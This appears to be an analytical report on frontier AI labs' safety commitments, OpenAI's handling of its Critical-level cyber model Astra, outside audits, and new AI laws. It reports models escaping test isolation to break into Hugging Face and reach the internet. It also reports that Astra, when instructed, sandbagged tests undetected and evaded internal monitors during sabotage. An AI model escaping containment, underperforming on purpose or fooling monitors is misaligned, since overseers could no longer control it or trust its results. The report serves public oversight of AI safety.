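The delay covered some internal use as well as public release. Anthropic held back full deployment of a new model among its employees while it continued testing. This matters for automated research because a model can speed up research inside the company even if it is never released to customers.

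The restriction was still limited. It allowed employees some use of the new model and did not cover the older models that were already helping with research when METR measured the speedup. The six weeks are long enough to finish the two goals due on 1 January, if those are on schedule, but they end almost six months before the deadline for stronger security across the company.

Anthropic also did not announce that it would stop training new models. Amodei still described halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He wanted companies to slow down instead, and proposed legislation with "speed limits" on AI improving itself.

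Anthropic took two steps in that direction. It gave evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, which could make its future claims about safeguards easier to check. It also said it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones. Amodei had suggested that legislation include a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after a large jump in capability.

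## OpenAI's Critical threshold arrives before its rules are ready, August to December 2026

Six months after first treating a model as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it repeated the warning and added that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines the threshold.

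OpenAI was already dealing with a security incident from July. During an internal cybersecurity test, some of its models had got past the controls isolating them and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's responses to the two events overlapped.

### What the 2025 framework left unwritten

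A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal.

An appendix to OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High models and ways to test them. For Critical models, OpenAI wrote only that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It had not yet defined that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It also promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

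OpenAI could reasonably leave the standard open in April 2025, because it had not yet treated any model as High and would have had to design defences against abilities that nobody had seen. Those reasons were much weaker by February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in cybersecurity and Critical was the only level left.

### What protected Astra when the evidence appeared

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical, and told the public the next day. By then it had monitors on many of its internal models, but not on every training run or experiment in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company had concentrated on models its staff were using and on its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the grades it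 receives.

After the July incident, OpenAI had also stopped research jobs in which a leading model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume. So some of Astra's most exposed work had probably stopped before anyone suspected the model was Critical.

In its announcement of 7 August, OpenAI said it had extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests. It was still introducing stricter isolation, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and was pausing any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, a "significant number" of these jobs were still paused. Much of OpenAI's research environment had evidently not been secure enough for a model of this kind.

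The safeguards for development were therefore late. OpenAI was supposed to have them in place by the time a model reached Critical, but it was still building them when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that threshold.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But the framework says "halt", and OpenAI kept training and testing Astra wherever the work met the new requirements. OpenAI could argue that the halt only had to last until it specified a Critical standard, and that the new requirements were that standard. However, it had described the requirements only in outline, and the framework does not say who decides when a standard is specific enough. Outsiders cannot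 tell whether development stopped for as long as it should have, so this promise is untestable.

### The August pause and the restart

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stops research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
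| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It classifies Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access; OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 1 October | That pause ends |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its new safeguards for research, internal use and release |

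The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI did not give exact dates, but it wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause had ended by then, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The July incident is therefore the more likely trigger, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". However, OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

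OpenAI held back its largest run for longer. It first wanted to do smaller training runs to study the models' behavior, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days after announcing these conditions, saying it had put the new requirements in place. It had not published what results would satisfy any of them, so only OpenAI knows how much evidence it required.

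The requirements for monitoring were more specific. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. From 7 August, this applied whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and tests.

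OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### Astra's classification and release

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included material from the test, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

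OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. It had decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as the framework requires.

At launch, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It also trained Astra to refuse more often. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about four-fifths fewer failures, though a patient attacker can keep trying. Astra refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered high-risk.

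OpenAI monitored Astra whenever a customer had it use tools, in case the model itself did something unauthorised. If the monitor flagged an action, ChatGPT might ask the user to review it, while a task running through a developer's own software would stop. OpenAI expected false alarms, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these could interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

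OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

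However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. When told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors OpenAI uses internally.

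OpenAI found these abilities by asking Astra to use them, and saw no sign that the model hid things of its own accord. But the finding weakens the case for release, because monitoring is supposed to catch the model if its training fails. The better the model can hide its intentions, the more safety depends on those intentions being harmless, and the more easily the model can fool the tests that suggest it behaves well. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed ways to check alignment that do not rely on reading a model's reasoning.

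OpenAI had promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a Critical model, and on its own judgment it kept that promise.

### The missing risk tiers

Eleven days after the release, The Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, made a new complaint about a different policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI had published the framework in May to show how its practices met legal requirements in California and the EU.

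In that document, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, each with its own protections. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, writes that OpenAI had since published reports on three major releases without giving a tier for any of the four risks. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project argued that this broke California's law, which requires a company to follow its published safety policy.

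OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship in almost the same words when it published the newer document in May, before the dispute.

The answer works best for cyberattacks. OpenAI had tested Astra's cyberattack capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, reported the results and put the model at the highest level, so a tier would have added little. The answer works much less well for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because the framework has no threshold for it. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence about Astra, including the monitoring results, but readers cannot tell which tier that evidence implies or what protections OpenAI must therefore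 provide.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but The Midas Project's account of what OpenAI promised is more convincing. OpenAI wrote these rules itself, barely three months before it released Astra, and assigning a tier takes far less work than most of the safeguards it did deliver. California's authorities would have to decide whether the omission was also illegal.

### A second escape and a wider pause

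On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, one of its research models gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. It then added blocks at two independent layers, so that a single failure would no longer let a model out.

According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August it had said that staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes if they could not show that a serious alarm was false. If that rule covered the September alert, the response took about five times as long as allowed.

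The episode also suggests that the conditions for restarting in August were too weak. OpenAI had spent weeks isolating its research systems, and a model still found a gap. But the breach was much smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI stopped more of its work in response than it had in August.

While the second pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for restarting. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and offered only initial guidelines.

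### The November measures

On 18 November OpenAI set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
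| Release | Customers | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI is strictest at the research stage because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Models in research have not finished their safety training, and they sometimes work in much larger groups than customers would use, such as the 10,000 AI agents that worked together on a famous mathematics problem. OpenAI now trains models without a live internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to break out.

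If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically and security staff receive an alert. A central system called Control Room can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researchers are running. The output also stops if Control Room fails.

The automatic stop is probably more valuable than the 35-second switch, because a faster switch helps only once somebody decides to use it. In September, the job ended more than two hours after the human investigation began, and most of that delay came before anyone had stopped the model.

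Internal use carries a different risk because the model has access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before allowing internal use, and monitors everything its leading models do. In February, it was reviewing its coding models' actions only after they happened.

OpenAI adds more tests for release, including outside tests of its most capable models. It says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence of safety falls short. This is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, although OpenAI decides what evidence is sufficient.

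### The framework that has not appeared

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new Preparedness Framework by early December. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, when the company published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra and announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. OpenAI published the measures of 18 November as a separate document.

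There are therefore no new thresholds to compare with the old ones. OpenAI classified Astra using the April 2025 definition of Critical, and it has not said publicly whether the new framework will keep that definition. In its August statement, OpenAI promised only to bring the new safeguards together and "better reflect the capabilities of future models".

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Astra became Critical on 1 September at the latest, so the update is at least three months late. Because of the delay, OpenAI could relax the new safeguards, which it describes as its current practice, without amending any policy. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggested in August that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made these emergency measures permanent.

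### A working policy or a late one?

There is a good case that the policy worked. OpenAI found the danger before it released the model and acted when it could not rule the danger out. It told the public within a day and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity. OpenAI did not invoke its clause about less careful rivals, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier that it did not need to slow down.

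But under an if-then commitment, a company pauses because its protections are not ready. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to stop some of its work, but also that it had not prepared in time. It had 16 months between publishing the framework and suspecting that Astra was Critical, and for the last six it was already treating models as High in cybersecurity. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before it needed the missing standard. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), so the newspaper's report adds little to the case.

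OpenAI's own analysis of the July incident is more damaging, because the company believes the safeguards it was already using for customers would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI had a working protection and was not applying it to the research models that needed it. Testers have to lower some safeguards to see what a model can do, but they could have kept separate monitors running during the test.

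OpenAI's framework reserved its strictest development rules for Critical models, and the company had not classified any model as Critical when its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Even if OpenAI had finished the Critical standard a year early, it might not have applied the standard to those models.

OpenAI's policy delayed Astra's release but did not get safeguards ready on time. The delay probably made the release safer, because the company used it to strengthen the protections customers received. It did much less to reduce the risk inside OpenAI, where the danger begins during training and where the company added its strongest controls only after models had escaped twice.

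## What outside audits count, and what the law now requires

Several outside groups have systematically scored AI companies' safety promises using public documents. They looked for evidence that a company had acted on its promises, and they examined the wording of its policy and any changes to that wording. None measured whether a safeguard arrived before a model became dangerous, because outsiders rarely know when that happens.

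### The White House commitments of 2023

Before most of the companies had safety policies, the Biden administration began asking AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and 16 had signed by July 2024. These included searching models for dangerous flaws, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

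The companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 13.3 percent for Apple to 83.3 percent for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, which covered cybersecurity, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on staff access. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, none scored above two-thirds, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which is impossible given those scores.) Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat program, and it narrowed its promise on insiders five months later.

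A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, but the company may still have some. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and some have good reason to keep security details private. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-made images and audio was 92.2 percent, partly because companies passed automatically if they made neither. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although it had closed its superalignment team that year. The scores reflect whether a company did something, but not whether it did enough or did it in time.

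### Scores for the written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the wording of twelve companies' safety policies. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will".

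The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A policy that combined the industry's best existing wording on each criterion would score 54 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept.

This method scores written policies without checking whether companies follow them, so a careless company with a detailed policy outscores a careful one with a terse policy. Anthropic's top score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

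Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft policy, a change readers can't see from the final version alone. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and xAI published the final policy the next month.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' practices as well as their policies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, sorted evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The July 2026 edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the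 same finding, so the two should count as one review.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Policy wording, 2025 | Index overall, July 2026 | Index grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
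| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column. The three studies' agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because they all rely heavily on what companies publish, and these two publish a lot.

The index is also the hardest of the three to check. The experts could decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence counted, not all of them graded every area, and their individual grades are confidential. Axios notes that several of them are prominent critics of how companies are developing advanced AI. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

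Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the experts, gave a harsher assessment than the grades. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, he said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies do not quite support this, since even Anthropic's version 3.0 requires the company to explain why the benefits justify the risk. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI held back Astra and Anthropic delayed its new model.

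### How the policies changed from version to version

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of seven companies' policies, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change only if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. The figures below combine the results for each company. "Weakened" includes commitments removed or moved to another document, and "same strength" includes those only reworded or clarified.

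| Company | Revisions by September 2026 | Revisions compared | Weakened | Strengthened | Same strength | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 2 | 103 | 14 | 25 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 23 | 17 | 32 | 19 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 43 | 23 | 109 | 22 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 25 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 27 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

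When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it three times out of four. If new commitments are also counted as changes, weakenings make up about 48 percent of roughly 480 changes. Neither figure is sufficient on its own, since a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to pause.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of the changes from the companies' own announcements and change logs. For 64 percent of the changes, readers could not tell which commitment had changed and in which direction. This share was higher for weakenings (70 percent) than for strengthenings (52 percent) because companies more often announced weakenings vaguely. If naming the general subject of a change counts as disclosure, companies failed to disclose 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings.

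Anthropic is the only company that publishes marked-up copies of its framework showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Meta changed its framework in March 2025 without giving it a new version number. It deleted a few words, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available.

The method has weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another, though excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 percent. The count gives every change equal weight, so Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every year instead of every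 six months counts as much as the removal of a promise to stop training.

Audits need to examine the wording of changes as well as count them, as Meta's main weakening shows. For a high-risk model, its 2025 framework said "Do not release", while its 2026 framework says "Deploy with mitigations". The change is less of a reversal than those phrases suggest, because both versions call for reducing the risk to moderate. The 2026 version allows release only with strong evidence that the mitigations can withstand attack and achieve that reduction.

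Counting whole revisions gives a similar picture for the three main companies:

| Company | Loosened on balance | Tightened on balance | Did both | Only clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.0, 2.2, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | None |
| OpenAI | 2 | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 | None |

Eight of the twelve revisions loosened the policy. Anthropic's versions 3.1 and 3.3 were the hardest to classify, because both also made a threshold easier to reach in one respect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies may update their policies as they learn more about the risks and how to test for them, so a revision is not in itself a failure.

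### The main promises by outcome

The next table lists the main promises that had a date or a clear trigger, except those not yet due, such as Anthropic's monitoring goals for 1 January 2027.

| Outcome | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | OpenAI: test GPT-4o before release | May 2024 | Tested in one week |
| Kept | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind: publish a framework | 10 February 2025 | Published in time |
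| Kept | Google DeepMind: implement its framework | Early 2025 | Done by February, on its own word |
| Kept | Anthropic: ASL-3 filters for customers | 22 May 2025 | In place |
| Kept | OpenAI: biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | In place |
| Kept | OpenAI: cyber misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | In place, with known jailbreaks |
| Kept | OpenAI: safeguards before releasing Astra | 3 September 2026 | In place, on its own judgment |
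| Kept | Anthropic: four smaller roadmap goals | April to September 2026 | Met on time or within about a week |
| Kept | Anthropic: find jailbreaks better than bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met in October 2026 |
| Late | Anthropic: test every three months | 2024 | Three days late |
| Late | Google: publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results | Release, spring 2025 | Weeks late |
| Late | xAI: finish its framework | 10 May 2025 | 102 days late |
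| Late | Anthropic: ASL-3 filters for contractors | 22 May 2025 | Missing until April 2026 |
| Late | OpenAI: safeguards while developing a Critical model | August 2026 | Still building them |
| Late | OpenAI: update its framework before a model is Critical | 1 September 2026 at the latest | Apparently unpublished in early December |
| Moved | Anthropic: study a secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September |
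| Narrowed | Anthropic: how often to test | Every three months | Every six, from October 2024 |
| Narrowed | Anthropic: ASL-3 security against insiders | 22 May 2025 | Excluded those with access eight days earlier |
| Narrowed | OpenAI: misalignment safeguards at High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | Limited to models with long-range autonomy |
| Withdrawn | OpenAI: 20% of its compute for superalignment | July 2027 | Closed the team in May 2024 |
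| Withdrawn | Anthropic: define ASL-4 | Before its first ASL-3 model | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Withdrawn | OpenAI: independent audits | At intervals it would set | Dropped in April 2025 |
| Withdrawn | Anthropic: pause if protections are not ready | When a model needs them | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Withdrawn | xAI: honesty limit for releases | Each release from August 2025 | Exceeded once, dropped in June 2026 |
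| Withdrawn | Anthropic: uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired in October, partly unmet |
| Untestable | Google DeepMind: an "adequate" safety margin in tests | From May 2024 | Never defined |
| Untestable | Anthropic: ASL-3 security for Claude Opus 4's weights | Before the launch in May 2025 | Start date unpublished |
| Untestable | OpenAI: security for High models | July 2025 | No test results published |
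| Untestable | OpenAI: halt development at Critical | August 2026 | Stopped some work, continued the rest |

Companies kept nine of the 29 promises listed, or 31 percent. This rate is unreliable because listing Anthropic's four smaller goals separately would raise it to 38 percent, and because a three-day delay counts as much as the withdrawn promise to pause. The order of events is more informative than the total. In all four cases where a safeguard against customer misuse was due at a release, the company had one working that day. Most of the failures involved protections inside the companies or rules they had yet to write.

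The selection of promises is also biased. Vague promises mostly drop out, so a company can avoid recorded failures by promising little. Google DeepMind appears alone in only three rows, compared with twelve for Anthropic and eleven for OpenAI, partly because it seldom committed to a date or a number. Famous failures are over-represented because journalists and watchdogs investigate missed promises but rarely report tests done on time. Unpublished security work, good or bad, is missing entirely.

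### What the law now requires

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety policy risked only its reputation. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements are that large developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks, report certain safety incidents, and do not punish whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

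SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its framework says. The law can penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but it does little to stop the company from loosening them first. A company that makes a material change to its framework doesn't need permission, but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

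The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to Zhu, signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, log how and why the frameworks changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office can use these documents to compare versions.

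New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that legislators had removed mandatory outside evaluation from the New York and California bills before they became law. In both states, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in a law it approved in 2026.

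CSIS observes that the strictest proposals failed and that the laws that passed resemble what the industry was already doing. These laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Has anyone enforced these rules?

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined or sued any company for breaking its own safety framework, though the attorney general could be investigating in private. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, over GPT-5.3-Codex and over the missing risk tiers, and OpenAI denies both accusations.

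A lack of penalties is weak evidence that companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general write detailed rules.

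*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more hopeful. It describes a system in which companies design their own protections and government bodies check their claims. But it also says that California still has to build up its capacity for such checks and decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over their AI agents' escapes from test environments. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

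### Do these laws discourage specific promises?

Laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks give them a reason to be vague. A company that promises to test every three months breaks its framework if it is three days late, but almost nothing would violate a promise to test "regularly". The $1 million fine is small, about 1.3 percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, but a finding that a company broke the law could hurt it in other ways.

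Some companies have also separated their legal compliance documents from their main safety policies. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. OpenAI wrote that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Separating the documents could let a company keep its more ambitious promises in one that it does not regard as legally binding, though a court might disagree.

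One of Anthropic's promises became vaguer when it moved from the company's main policy to its compliance framework. In version 2.2 of the main policy, Anthropic called for plans to audit its security program and said it expected these to include checks on a sample of its controls and regular tests by renowned expert attackers. Zhu traced this to a passage in the compliance framework saying that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", which would be much harder to violate.

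Some companies had already weakened their commitments before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025, and Google DeepMind removed numbers from its thresholds that September. xAI kept its two numerical limits in the version it wrote to comply with the law, then dropped them six months later. In Zhu's comparisons, weakenings made up 78 percent of changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72 percent afterwards. There are too few revisions to show that the law had any effect. The law probably adds to companies' existing temptation to be vague.

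Zhu suggests requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would make weakened commitments easier to spot, but it would not require companies to promise anything specific. Regulators would have to set a minimum level of detail to do that.

### The White House Accord's deadlines

The federal government has taken a voluntary route. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced two dates for putting it into practice:

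- **31 December 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to have formed internal safety teams and hired outside auditors.
- **31 January 2027:** Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due.

Outsiders should easily be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. They will learn less about whether its safeguards work, because auditors may have to start a month before the minimum standards exist. The audits' usefulness will depend on what those standards require, how much the auditors can see, and whether they can publish their findings.

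## Difficulty, commercial pressure or both

Companies delivered late, postponed, narrowed or withdrew 16 of the 29 main promises. Perhaps the work was harder than they had expected, or perhaps they put sales and speed first. In its defence, Anthropic has argued that a company that stops while its rivals continue loses its influence and makes the world little safer. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about which promises companies break and when.

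### Tests that can no longer rule danger out

Until 2025, a company could argue that a model was safe because it did worse than experts on biology questions. Then OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). A company can't make that argument about a model that scores this high, but the score doesn't prove the model is dangerous, because answering a question about growing cells is different from keeping cells alive.

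The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety filters.

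The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written procedures, and they had to pick their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

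| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance, and the difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

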